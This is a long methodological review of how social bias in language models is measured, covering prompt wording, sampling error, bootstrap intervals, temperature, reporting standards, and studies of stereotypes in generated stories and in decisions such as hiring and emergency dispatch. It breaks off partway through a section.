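Many bias tests make their purpose obvious. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) examines whether this changes the result. Gao and Kreiss gave six open models prompts about a person with a physical feature such as a moustache or long hair, and measured the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". The prompts varied in whether they mentioned gender and in whether they gave an instruction or plain text for the model to continue.

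Gao and Kreiss compared the pronoun probabilities between versions using the total variation distance. For most models, the distance averaged about 0.5, which means that about half of the probability moved to a different pronoun. It doesn't mean that half of the answers flipped, as they describe it. Mentioning gender generally had a larger effect than adding an instruction. "He" consistently became less likely and "they" more likely, with the change for "she" in between.

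Gao and Kreiss call this a "testing mode" but don't claim that the models know they are being tested. A model may have learned from its training text that passages about gender bias use "they" more often, and it would then continue such a passage in the same style.

Several of the paired prompts differ in more than how obvious the test is. One asks for the first word that comes to mind, while its counterpart asks for a "gendered pronoun". The published multiple-choice prompts also offer different answers. The version that doesn't mention gender includes "He" and "She", while the version that does includes "He" and "They", so a model is almost bound to choose "they" more often in the second. The mismatched answers affect one of the four tasks, so they can't explain the whole result, but they make the average effect hard to interpret.

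Gao and Kreiss ran a cleaner experiment on a 2023 benchmark in which models link words with men or women. They added only the words "Gender Bias Test:" to the start of each prompt. On one set of questions, the bias score of Flan-T5-xl, an older open model, fell from 0.85 to 0.24. The score of Flan-T5-large, a smaller version, went from 0.42 to −0.10, reversing the direction of the bias.

A lower bias score may not mean fairer answers, because a model that replies "women" to nearly every question also scores low, since it links no particular word with women. The entropy of Flan-T5-xl's answers fell from 0.98 to 0.53, so the model had started giving one of the two answers much more often. The experiment also needs a control prefix such as "Reading Test:", because any added words might change the apparent bias, as they did for GPT-2 in the study by Zhao and colleagues.

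Testers should avoid revealing their purpose in the prompts. If every prompt mentions gender bias, a benchmark may show how a model behaves when someone raises the subject, but managers rarely raise it when they ask for a job description.

### Measurement error or real behaviour

*Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) examines whether models' biases match social stereotypes stably or only because the tests lack context. If the match is stable, the tester should treat differences between wordings as errors and average them out. Otherwise, the differences are part of the model's behaviour, and averaging hides what individual users will get.

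Some sensitivity clearly comes from the measurement. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six general benchmarks with 12 templates. They found that much of the variation came from scoring by token probabilities or by strict matching, which can reject a correct answer phrased in unexpected words. The models themselves were more consistent than earlier work had suggested. But these scoring methods can't explain much of the 5 to 14 points in the test of five equivalent questions, because the models gave a plain yes or no and the researchers read it from the text.

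Whether a change in the result after rewording counts as error depends on the claim. Suppose a model agrees with a stereotype under one of five equivalent wordings. For a claim about the model's general tendency, all five wordings count equally, and the best estimate is that the model agrees a fifth of the time. But a company whose product uses only that one wording will get the stereotype every time, so the average would be a less accurate measurement for the company than the result for that wording alone.

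Certain designs can separate the possible causes:

| Design | What it separates |
|---|---|
| Repeat the identical prompt as often as the reworded ones | The effect of wording from random variation |
| Score the same answers by a second method | Changes in the answers from faults in the scoring |
| Reword matching questions about people who differ only in, say, coat colour | Sensitivity connected with social groups from general instability |
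| Measure a wording's effect on half of the statements and check it on the other half | A lasting effect from a lucky set of statements |
| Take the wordings from real requests | Effects that users will meet from effects that only testers produce |

BiAxisBias includes repeated prompts. This control should be routine, because without it every changed answer would have looked like an effect of wording. The comparison with coat colours should also be used more often. If a model switches between two coat colours as readily as between a man and a woman, it is inconsistent, and training it on examples about gender is unlikely to fix that.

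For anyone about to deploy a model, the most useful wordings to add are those from real users. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) takes a step toward this by inserting common mistakes of second-language writers into established benchmarks and changing nothing else. Many people write English this way, so if the mistakes raise a model's bias, those people will encounter the higher bias even if a researcher would call it noise. A company that samples wordings from its usage logs should report the bias for the worst common wording along with the average.

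## How many contexts and repeated answers are needed

A tester who adds wordings and contexts to a bias test has to decide how to divide a limited number of answers among the prompts. Two hundred answers could come from asking one prompt 200 times or from asking 200 prompts once each. The best split depends on whether the tester wants to measure the model's average bias or how much its bias varies.

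### Splitting a fixed number of answers

Suppose a tester samples k contexts at random, collects n answers in each, and calculates the share of answers that are male. The standard error is the typical distance between this estimate and the true average:

Standard error² = context variance / k + average within-context variance / (k × n)

Within-context variance is the sampling noise of a single answer, p(1 − p). If the model's average probability for men is 0.6 and its standard deviation between contexts is 0.2, the context variance is 0.04. The average within-context variance is then 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.04 = 0.20. These are the results for 200 answers:

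| Contexts | Answers in each | Standard error | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.20 | ±0.40 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.055 | ±0.11 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.045 | ±0.09 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.035 | ±0.07 |

The second term of the formula is 0.20 / 200 = 0.001 in every row, because it depends only on the total number of answers. More contexts reduce the first term, so one answer per context is best for estimating an average. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a different statistic. The equal-budget test by Gan and colleagues also favoured breadth over repetition. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), a test on general-knowledge questions that repeated every call three times had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a design planned from a small pilot.

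The first row is the most misleading, because a tester who looks only at the 200 answers will calculate a margin of about ±0.06. That margin is correct for the one prompt, but the margin for the model's average over contexts is more than six times as wide.

The rule assumes that new contexts are available and cost nothing. If a company uses only 20 fixed prompts and tests all of them, the first term disappears, and only more answers can reduce the error. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for dividing a budget between tasks and repeats. On a programming benchmark with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, the method narrowed the confidence interval in 15 of 16 configurations, by a median of 30.6%.

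Unequal weights reduce the effective number of contexts, which equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the ten most frequent Wikipedia templates of Liu and colleagues, this number is 4.3, because "said that" has so much weight. If the standard deviation across contexts were 0.2, the standard error would be about 0.10 even with exact probabilities. Their results tables have no error intervals, so readers can't tell which of the small gaps between models would remain in a new sample of sentences.

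Prompt wording and the choice of judge also add error. If equivalent wordings shift a model's score with a standard deviation of 0.05, a test with one wording has an error of at least 0.05, no matter how many contexts it covers. With 200 contexts, the total error is 0.061 for one wording and 0.041 for five wordings spread evenly over the contexts. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, differences between three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the final score, and prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. A tester scoring free-text answers may therefore reduce error more by adding a second judge than by adding another hundred contexts.

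### Why one answer per context cannot measure volatility

The best design for the average is useless for volatility. The three imaginary models below all have an average probability of 0.6 for men.

| Probability for men | Variance of single answers | Chance that two answers in the same context agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 in every context | 0.24 | 52% |
| Varies between contexts with a standard deviation of 0.2 | 0.24 | 60% |
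| 1 in 60% of contexts and 0 in the rest | 0.24 | 100% |

With one answer from each of 200 contexts, each model would produce about 120 male answers and 80 female ones. The first model, which never changes its lean, would therefore look the same as the third, which completely reverses it. A second answer from each context would distinguish them, because the third model always repeats itself.

Two answers per context are still too few to distinguish the first model from the second reliably. With 100 contexts, the observed agreement has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and the two models differ by only 8. For the second model, 200 answers give the most precise estimate of context variance when split into about five answers in each of 40 contexts, but the standard error is still about 0.019 for a true value of 0.04. Reducing it to 0.005 would take about 2,800 answers, so a sample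 large enough to estimate the average well can be far too small to estimate the spread.

### How a fair model comes to look volatile

Sampling noise also raises measures of spread. Suppose a fair model gives each gender a probability of 0.5 in every context, and a tester collects ten answers per context. The number of male answers follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in ten tosses of a fair coin. The tester calculates the strongest stereotype score from the observed share, so six male answers out of ten give 0.6 / 0.5 − 1 = 0.2.

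| Male answers out of 10 | Probability | Strongest score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 252 / 1,024 | 0 |
| 4 or 6 | 420 / 1,024 | 0.2 |
| 3 or 7 | 240 / 1,024 | 0.4 |
| 2 or 8 | 90 / 1,024 | 0.6 |
| 1 or 9 | 20 / 1,024 | 0.8 |
| 0 or 10 | 2 / 1,024 | 1.0 |

Multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results gives an expected discrimination risk of 252 / 1,024 = 0.246, although the true value is zero. Over many contexts, the accidental male and female leanings cancel, so prejudice risk is close to zero and nearly all of the 0.246 is volatility risk.

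For any even number of answers n, the result is the probability of an exact tie:

Expected discrimination risk of a fair model = C(n, n/2) / 2ⁿ ≈ √(2 / (πn))

C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the n answers. The risk is 0.5 with two answers, 0.080 with 100 and 0.025 with 1,000, so halving the false volatility takes four times as many answers. With one answer per context, the fair model scores 1, as does the randomly stereotyped reference model.

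These errors are large compared with real results. A fair model tested with 100 sampled answers per context would score higher than ALBERT, whose gender volatility of 0.076 was the highest that Liu and colleagues found. They calculated their figures from token probabilities, but anyone who repeats the test by sampling answers from a closed model will get these errors.

The noise also inflates volatility more for a fair model than for a biased one. If a model gives men a probability of 0.8 in every context, ten answers will rarely contain a female majority, so its false volatility is only about 0.003, compared with 0.246 for the fair model. A tester could easily conclude that the fair model is erratic and the biased one dependable, even though context doesn't change either model's probabilities.

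In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) found the same flaw in measures of how much a classifier's performance differs between groups of people. All six measures they simulated were too high on average, including the variance and the gap between the best and worst groups. For a fixed number of people, the error grew with the number of groups, since each group had fewer members. The disparity measured in an audit can therefore be larger by language than by age merely because there are more language groups than age groups.

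### Removing the noise

The cleanest remedy is to read exact token probabilities, which have no sampling noise. In the earlier example with 200 contexts, this reduces the standard error of the average from 0.035 to 0.014. It also removes the false volatility. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this method for tests in which the model answers without reasoning first.

If the tester has only sampled answers, subtracting the expected noise corrects the variance:

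Corrected context variance = observed variance of the shares − average of p̂(1 − p̂) / (n − 1)

Here p̂ is the observed share of male answers in a context. In the running example with ten answers per context, the observed variance will be about 0.06, of which 0.02 is noise, leaving the correct 0.04. With one answer per context, the correction becomes 0 / 0, which again shows that a single answer carries no information about spread. Lum and colleagues divide by n rather than n − 1, which removes slightly too little when n is small. They also set negative results to zero, which is sensible for one published figure, but averaging many such estimates would bring back some of the upward bias.

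Volatility risk has no equally simple correction because it uses absolute values, but a tester can simulate the noise. For each occupation, the tester takes the average share of male answers, generates new answers that are male with that probability in every context, and calculates volatility risk from them. Repeating this a thousand times shows how much volatility chance alone would produce. If the measured value is 0.25 and the simulations centre on 0.246, the tester has found no sign of real volatility.

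The tester can also check discrimination risk by splitting the answers in each context in half. The tester uses one half to decide which gender the model favours and the other to measure how strongly the model favours that gender. A fair model scores zero on average, because any chance lean in the first half is independent of the answers in the second. The method somewhat underestimates weak real preferences, because the tester sometimes picks the wrong gender from the first half.

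### Intervals that resample whole contexts

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data already collected. For a test with 20 contexts, the program picks 20 of them at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the answers from each one it picks. It then recalculates the statistic, and repeats the whole process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a free program for analysing model tests, includes this method for repeated answers to the same question.

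Resampling individual answers treats 200 answers from 20 contexts as 200 independent observations. In the running example, this gives a standard error of 0.035, but the true value is 0.055. Miller found a larger discrepancy on a reading test with several questions per passage, where the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

The unit to resample depends on the claim. Gan and colleagues calculated four intervals for the gap of 4.25 percentage points between their reworded and identical prompts:

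| What the bootstrap resamples | 95% interval, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Pairs of model and statement | 0.97 to 7.47 |
| Statements, each with all eight models | 0.62 to 8.00 |
| Models, each with all its statements | −0.53 to 8.97 |
| Both models and statements | −2.38 to 11.06 |

The first two intervals support a claim about these eight models. The last two include zero, so the data don't support a claim about models in general.

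Uncertainty intervals based only on reruns of the same questions are usually too narrow to support general claims. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a leaderboard for AI agents. In the published results, the intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. All 16 pairs overlapped once the intervals also accounted for the choice of tasks and of the software around the model.

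A bootstrap doesn't correct an inflated statistic, and it can inflate it further. Lum and colleagues kept their groups fixed and redrew the people within each group. The original data already contained sampling noise, and redrawing added a second layer. For a group of size n with true rate p, the variance of the redrawn rate is

2p(1 − p) / n − p(1 − p) / n²

With p = 0.5 and n = 10, this is 0.0475, compared with 0.025 in the original data. Their "double-corrected" estimator subtracts both layers from every bootstrap sample. They tested it on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with about 5,000 people in 100 groups. The table gives the percentage of 95% intervals that contained the true variance between groups.

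| Simulated groups | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal performance | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.7 |
| Unequal sizes, equal performance | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.3 |
| Equal sizes, unequal performance | 15.4 | 67.6 | 94.9 |
| Unequal sizes, unequal performance | 10.4 | 60.4 | 93.0 |

They then trained a classifier on 1994 US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000. The uncorrected intervals indicated that the share of high earners it correctly identified differed by race and by age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. This doesn't establish that the classifier treated the groups equally, because the oldest age group made up 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people.

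The double correction is appropriate when the list of contexts is fixed and the bootstrap redraws the answers. If the bootstrap instead resamples whole contexts and keeps their answers unchanged, the answers aren't sampled a second time, so one correction is enough. For prejudice risk, the interval should be for the signed average score. The absolute value of that average can't fall below zero, so its bootstrap interval will almost always exclude zero, even for a fair model.

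### Comparing models and testing many groups

Two models being compared should answer the same contexts. If "announced that" pushes both towards men, the tester can remove the shared effect by subtracting one model's score from the other's in each context. With a standard error of 0.055 for each model and a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the standard error of the difference is 0.055. Ignoring the pairing would give 0.077.

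Miller provides a formula for the number of contexts. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, it is

Contexts = 7.85 × (variance of the true differences + 2 × within-context variance / n) / d²

The next table applies it to a difference of 0.05 between two models like the running example, again with a correlation of 0.5 between their true probabilities.

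| Readout | Contexts | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per context | 1,382 | 1,382 |
| Ten answers per context | 252 | 2,520 |
| Exact probabilities | 126 | None |

In an example, Miller calculates that a test needs 969 questions, and so advises that new tests have at least 1,000. But with the correlation Miller assumes, the variance of the differences should be 1/12, not 1/9, so 727 questions would be enough.

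Repeated answers help more when comparing models than when testing a single model, because pairing the models' results on the same questions removes much of the variation between questions but leaves the sampling noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that this noise usually exceeded the remaining variation between questions. On 164 programming problems, pairing results and averaging repeated answers reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. These tests measured ability, and the results could differ for a bias test with very different contexts.

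Testing many groups creates false alarms. If a model were fair to all 120 occupations in a test, about six would still show a "significant" bias at the 5% level. Holm's method compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first failure. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg method compares the i-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × i/m and accepts every result up to the last one that passes. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. For p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.035 and 0.30, Holm accepts two findings and Benjamini-Hochberg accepts four. Benjamini-Hochberg is better for choosing occupations to investigate, and Holm is better for publicly accusing a model of bias against a particular group.

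The correction for multiple comparisons has to include every test the researcher ran, not only the ones in the published table. Chandrahas compared nine models' scores on a general-knowledge test, which makes 36 pairs. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were no longer significant, although each would have been significant if tested alone.

### What temperature changes

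Setting the temperature to zero removes random sampling, though repeated answers from hosted models can still vary. The differences between contexts remain and usually grow, because probabilities of 0.55 in one context and 0.45 in another become 1 and 0.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In the running example, if the probabilities roughly follow a bell curve, about 69% of contexts favour men, so a test at temperature zero would estimate 0.69 instead of 0.60. With 200 contexts, its standard error would be 0.033, only slightly below the 0.035 from one ordinary answer per context. Any stereotype score calculated from the temperature-zero answers would also be extreme, and discrimination risk would be 1 for every model that always named a man or a woman.

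A majority vote has a milder version of the same effect. If the true probability of a male answer is 0.60, the majority of three answers will be male 65% of the time. *DIF* (2025), a benchmark for implicit bias, used the most common of three answers and found that changing the temperature added considerable noise to the scores, with no clear pattern across models.

Other bias tests disagree on the direction of the effect:

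- In a test of Nepali stereotypes, *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that average agreement with biased statements rose from 0.36 to 0.43 as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. Bias in text completions had no steady relationship with temperature.
- *FAIRGAMER* (2025), which tests models that play video-game characters, found slightly fairer decisions at higher temperatures. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the fairness score improved by at most about 5%.
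- *B-score* (2025) describes 1,000 separate requests to GPT-4o for a digit. At temperature zero it always gave the same answer, and at 1.5 it still chose 7 about 40% of the time, compared with 10% for an even spread.

There seems to be no general way to correct results from one temperature to another, because the effect depends on how the probabilities are distributed. A model that leans strongly toward one answer will still lean that way when sampling becomes more random.

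Low temperature can also distort effect sizes, which divide the difference between two groups by the spread of individual answers. If the difference is 0.1 points on a rating scale, the effect size is 0.2 when the standard deviation is 0.5, but 2 when it is 0.05. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) found effects as large as 21.6 at low temperatures, while none in the human studies it used for comparison exceeded 2.0. Some effects also changed direction with the temperature. A bias report should therefore give the difference in ordinary units, such as percentage points.

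A test should use the same temperature as the product. A hiring tool that runs at temperature zero will give the same answer to every applicant with the same file, so a test at zero describes what applicants will experience. A test of a chatbot that runs at 1 should also run at 1 and average over enough answers.

### What a report must state

There is no settled standard for reporting such tests. In 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on draft guidance, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. For a test of social bias, another researcher needs at least the following:

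- **Model:** the exact version, the date of the test, the system prompt, the temperature and other sampling settings, and whether the model reasoned before answering.
- **Groups and standard:** the full word lists, the reference probability and the reason for choosing it.
- **Contexts:** every template with its weight, where it came from, and whether the claim covers only those contexts or others like them. Gan and colleagues also ask for the task, role, source and tone of each prompt.
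- **Answers:** the number per context, the counts of refusals and neutral answers, and the total probability of the relevant words if the test reads tokens.
- **Coding:** the judge's version and instructions, and its agreement with people.
- **Statistics:** the formula, any correction for noise, the unit that the bootstrap resampled, and the number of comparisons, including unpublished ones.

Wang adds that a report has to specify which noise its error bars cover, since "±3 points" can describe variation across new answers, new questions or both. For the running example, an adequate statement would be: "The average probability for men was 0.60 (95% interval 0.49 to 0.71, resampling contexts), from 20 randomly sampled contexts with ten answers each at temperature 1." Publishing every answer with its context lets readers recalculate the result with different weights, another reference probability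 or another measure of spread.

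## What the measures show in recent models and whether it predicts decisions

Recent models get nearly perfect scores on the best-known tests. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scores 99.7% on BBQ. Studies that compare thousands of free answers still find many stereotypes in such models, but there is much weaker evidence that these stereotypes lead to unequal decisions about people.

### Stereotypes in 650,000 stories

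In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one of 79 traits for the main character, such as a low income, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. The model made up everything else. Each model wrote one story per language for each of the 2,844 combinations, which gave about 650,000 stories in total. Three language models then recorded each character's traits in 19 categories, including age, religion and job.

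The researchers looked for associations in two steps:

1. For each pair of categories, such as job and religion, they counted how often every combination occurred. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a table at least this uneven if the two categories were unrelated. They kept the pairs that were clearly related.
2. Within those tables, they tested whether each combination, such as a finance job and being Jewish, was more common than expected. They corrected for the number of tests with the Benjamini-Yekutieli method, a stricter relative of Benjamini-Hochberg that allows for tests that depend on one another.

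A combination also needed a lift of at least 2:

Lift = P(added trait | trait in the prompt) / P(added trait)

If 2% of all characters were Jewish, but 10% of those with finance jobs were, the lift would be 5. The procedure found 1,580 different associations. These are some from the analysis that pooled all ten languages:

| Trait in the prompt | Trait the model added | Models | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
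| Basic education | Manual job | 23 of 23 | 2.7 |
| Non-binary | Job in the arts | 23 of 23 | 2.9 |
| Job in business, finance or law | Jewish | 12 of 23 | 8.8 |
| Jewish | Job in business, finance or law | 9 of 23 | 2.4 |
| Administrative job | Woman | 6 of 23 | 2.4 |
| Woman | Administrative job | 3 of 23 | 2.5 |

The figures come from the project's website. The paper gives 12 models, not nine, for the link from Jewish characters to finance.

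Because of the lift rule, the test can hardly detect one of the most studied stereotypes, that administrative assistants are women. Lift cannot exceed 1 divided by the trait's overall frequency. According to Le Jeune and colleagues, GPT-5.4 made about 60% of its characters women. Even if every administrative assistant in its stories were a woman, the lift would be 1 / 0.6 = 1.67, too low for the association to count. GPT-5 Mini made about 60% of its characters men, so the same stereotype could reach a lift of 2.5. The table's count of six models is therefore probably too low.

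The researchers asked 247 people in the UK to rate whether associations reinforce a harmful stereotype, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each person rated 50 associations, and each association received about eight ratings. The researchers counted an association as harmful if its median rating was at least 4. Each model produced between 20 (MiniMax M2.5) and 45 (Gemini 3 Flash) harmful associations, alongside about 200 benign ones. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

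A story can count as "harmful" here even if it reflects a real pattern. People with low incomes do have less education on average, but raters objected to stories that keep repeating the link. The panel was 90% White and may have missed stereotypes that would be obvious to readers in India or Ukraine.

The models' average ratings of the same associations correlated with people's at 0.62. The models rated stereotypes about gender as more harmful than people did, and stereotypes about income, education and religion as less harmful. Asking a model to check its own stories would therefore work worst for some of the stereotypes it produces most. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes reduced harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

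### Do stereotypes change with the language?

Le Jeune and colleagues found that about half of the harmful associations a model produced were confined to one or two languages. In English, for example, models often portrayed Latin American immigrants as having little education. They linked rural life to illiteracy almost only in languages associated with developing countries.

The share of associations confined to one or two languages is probably too high, because each trait has only 36 stories per model in a single language. Suppose 10% of all characters have some trait, but 25% of the characters in one group do. That is nine of the group's 36 stories. Chance alone would produce nine or more about 0.8% of the time, which would often not be significant after correcting for dozens of comparisons. With all ten languages pooled, the same rate would give 90 of 360 stories where 36 were expected,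 which would easily be significant. An association could therefore be equally strong in all ten languages but reach significance in only two.

Another of the researchers' comparisons is more convincing. For each language, they listed the majority identities and the protected minorities among its speakers. Models generally produced more harmful associations about a minority in the languages where it is a minority, and fewer about the majority. Small samples alone would not produce that pattern. There were exceptions, such as more harmful associations about Christians in the languages of mostly Christian countries.

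By contrast, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, found that prompting in Chinese or Russian did not make the results more favourable to China or Russia. They tested 16 open models on sentences about politicians, countries and companies in English, Chinese and Russian. Each sentence contained enough information to determine the answer, so changing the name should have made no difference. For example, a sentence might describe a plan whose funding claims collapsed under scrutiny, and the model had to judge whether the country behind it was credible. Changing Sweden to Algeria affected the judgement. In all three languages, models favoured Western countries over the Global South and left-wing politicians over right-wing ones.

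Both findings can be true, because a story in Hindi will probably be set in India and the model fills it with people and prejudices from that setting, while a fixed sentence about Sweden is about Sweden in any language. A company that tests its chatbot only in English may learn a fair amount about the model's bias about named countries, but less about the characters it invents for users who write in Hindi.

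### Associations that nobody listed in advance

StereoTales can only find links between traits on its list. Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026), in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, let the descriptions come from the stories. They had three small open models write about people of different genders, races and religions in 87 places, from schools to hospitals. Another model extracted descriptions such as "nervous" or "supports a friend", and software merged those with similar meanings. For each type of place, the researchers then calculated a distinctiveness score:

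Score = (stories about this group with the description − the same count for the group with the fewest) / all stories about this group

Descriptions were kept if their score was above zero and a chi-squared test found a difference between groups at the 5% level. Those that are true by definition, such as "female" for women, were then removed. The results include links that few testers would have thought to look for, such as between Black characters and entrepreneurship, and familiar ones, such as between Asian characters and difficulty communicating.

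Pan and colleagues take a high score to mean that a description is much more common for one group than for any other, but the formula compares each group only with the group that has the lowest rate. If "nervous" appeared in 30, 29, 28 and 10 of 100 stories about four groups, the first three would all have positive scores. Their published examples do include "anxious" for both White and Asian characters in legal settings. They also describe no correction for the number of descriptions tested, so some of the associations are probably due to chance.

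The number of associations also depends on the prompt. With a neutral prompt, Llama 3.2 3B produced 277 associations for women and 167 for men. When the prompt asked for difficulties and conflict, it produced 524 and 329. The framework is useful for finding associations to retest on new stories, but its counts are a poor basis for ranking models.

### Are newer and larger models worse?

*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, the source of the ratings described earlier, also gave models a word association test. Each model assigned Straattaal words and their standard Dutch equivalents to one of two names, such as Samira or Laura. A score of 1 means the model assigned every Straattaal word to the name associated with a migration background and every standard word to the other name, while a score of 0 means there was no overall pattern.

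| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.05 |

The paper's abstract links stronger associations to newer and larger models. The two most capable commercial models do show the strongest associations, but size alone doesn't explain the ranking, since Gemma's smaller version scored higher than its larger one and Qwen3 30B barely showed the association.

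Forty Dutch speakers who took a similar test scored 0.84, about the same as the top models. In 100 of 160 tests, they sorted every word according to the stereotype, which suggests that they had noticed the two categories and applied a rule. The researchers therefore doubt that the test measures implicit attitudes. In a model, a high score may also reflect knowledge that Straattaal developed among young people from migrant communities. The score does not measure whether a model would treat someone who says "doekoe" for money worse.

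Elbouanani and colleagues report that bias increases with model size, with average scores of 0.105 for larger models and 0.076 for smaller ones. However, the way they standardise the scores changes how this result should be interpreted. For each sentence, they subtract the average result over all countries (or politicians, or companies) and divide by the standard deviation, which removes the size of the effect. They then average over about 1,000 sentences. A model that changes its probabilities by only 0.001, but always in favour of Sweden, will therefore get a higher score than one that changes them by 0.2 in favour of a different country each time.

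Their score therefore measures how consistently a model favours the same names. Preferences seem steadier in larger models and in English (0.203, against 0.085 in Chinese and 0.088 in Russian), but the names may not have more influence on the answers in either case. Instruction training lowered the score from 0.432 to 0.346. However, the paper gives the same two numbers for the variation between languages, so one of these uses is probably a mistake.

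### From association to decision

Researchers doubted the link between associations and decisions well before these models existed. In 2021, Goldfarb-Tarrant and others compared bias measured inside hundreds of trained models with the same models' bias in practical tasks, and found no reliable correlation. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, describes this work and tests the same question on eight recent models, using Chilean surnames, some of which people in Santiago associate with the elite.

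To measure association, Abdullah X gave each model only a surname and had it divide 100 points between possible levels of status, such as more and less prestigious universities. In the test of decisions, the models scored 192 invented applicants for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid. The applicant's record stayed the same and only the name changed.

Elite surnames received more high-status points than common ones in every model, from 6 more for GPT-5.4 Nano to 62 more for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But for five of the eight models, including Gemini, the effect of surnames on decisions was within 0.10 standard deviations of zero, which Abdullah X had decided in advance was too small to matter. Results for the other three were less certain. The largest effect favouring elite names was 0.095 standard deviations, for Llama 4 Maverick, which had one of the weakest associations between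 elite surnames and high status.

Across eight models, the correlation between association and decision effects was 0.20. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, which is too wide to rule out a strong relationship. The decision effects were also nearly all close to zero, so there was little variation to predict. Gemini had a strong association but almost no effect on decisions, so a high association score doesn't necessarily mean unequal treatment.

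These applicants had clear records, though, and a model that can calculate a score from those records gains little from using the name. According to the Straattaal study, however, *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that models linked dialect speakers with traits such as carelessness, and that these associations affected simulated hiring. Carelessness is more directly relevant to hiring than a surname's prestige, so the kind of association may matter as well as its strength.

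Results from one kind of decision may not carry over to another, either. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) scored eight models for fairness on 12 datasets. Across its published scores, fairness on BBQ correlates at 0.88 with fairness in recruitment, but at −0.86 with fairness in classifying legal cases. Three small Llama models account for most of both correlations, which shrink to 0.33 and −0.27 without them. BBQ therefore seems to separate weak models from strong ones in recruitment, but it is little help in choosing among the strong ones and could mislead a court choosing a model.

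### Emergency calls

*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured decisions directly. Eleven models read transcripts of invented emergency calls and gave each a priority level from 1 (no officer needed) to 5 (an immediate specialised response). The study used 15 pairs of calls in English and Mandarin. In the religion and race pairs, only one version included a detail such as a hijab or "a Black man". In the gender pairs, a man in one version was replaced by a woman in the other.

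The details hardly changed the priority when the call described violence in progress, such as a stabbing. The average size of the shift was 0.015 levels for these calls and 0.207 for the others, where the right priority was less obvious. All 34 shifts of half a level or more occurred in the less obvious calls. The clear evidence in the Chilean study may also explain its small effects.

Averaged over all the calls in each category, the shift was 0.193 levels for religious appearance, 0.117 for gender and 0.082 for race. Mandarin roughly doubled the effect of gender (0.154, against 0.079 in English) and halved the effect of race (0.055, against 0.109). The direction depended heavily on the call:

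| Call | Change | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man leaves a backpack in a subway station | He appears to be Muslim | +0.385 | +0.227 |
| A man with a backpack stands near a monument for 30 minutes | He appears to be Muslim | −0.233 | −0.261 |
| A stranger follows the caller at night | The caller is a woman instead of a man | +0.267 | +0.368 |
| A man follows the caller at night | The caller describes him as Black | −0.220 | −0.110 |

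These are averages over the 11 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered the priority of the monument call by 1.667 levels in English and 2 levels in Mandarin.

Combining the two calls about backpacks, in which the decision could send armed police, would hide most of this. In English, the average shift is only (0.385 − 0.233) / 2 = 0.076, but the average size of the shifts is 0.309. The difference, 0.233, is the equivalent of volatility risk.

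The race result is hard to interpret without a version in which the caller describes a White man. Any description of the suspect might change the priority, and models may also be overcorrecting for a familiar stereotype. The results for individual models are less certain than 30 runs per version would suggest. Guey and colleagues ran ten wordings three times each at temperature zero, which provides closer to ten independent results than 30.

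### Why a model can picture men and still choose women

Several experiments have found that language models favour women when making hiring decisions, although the twelve older models in the Prejudice-Volatility study linked most occupations with men.

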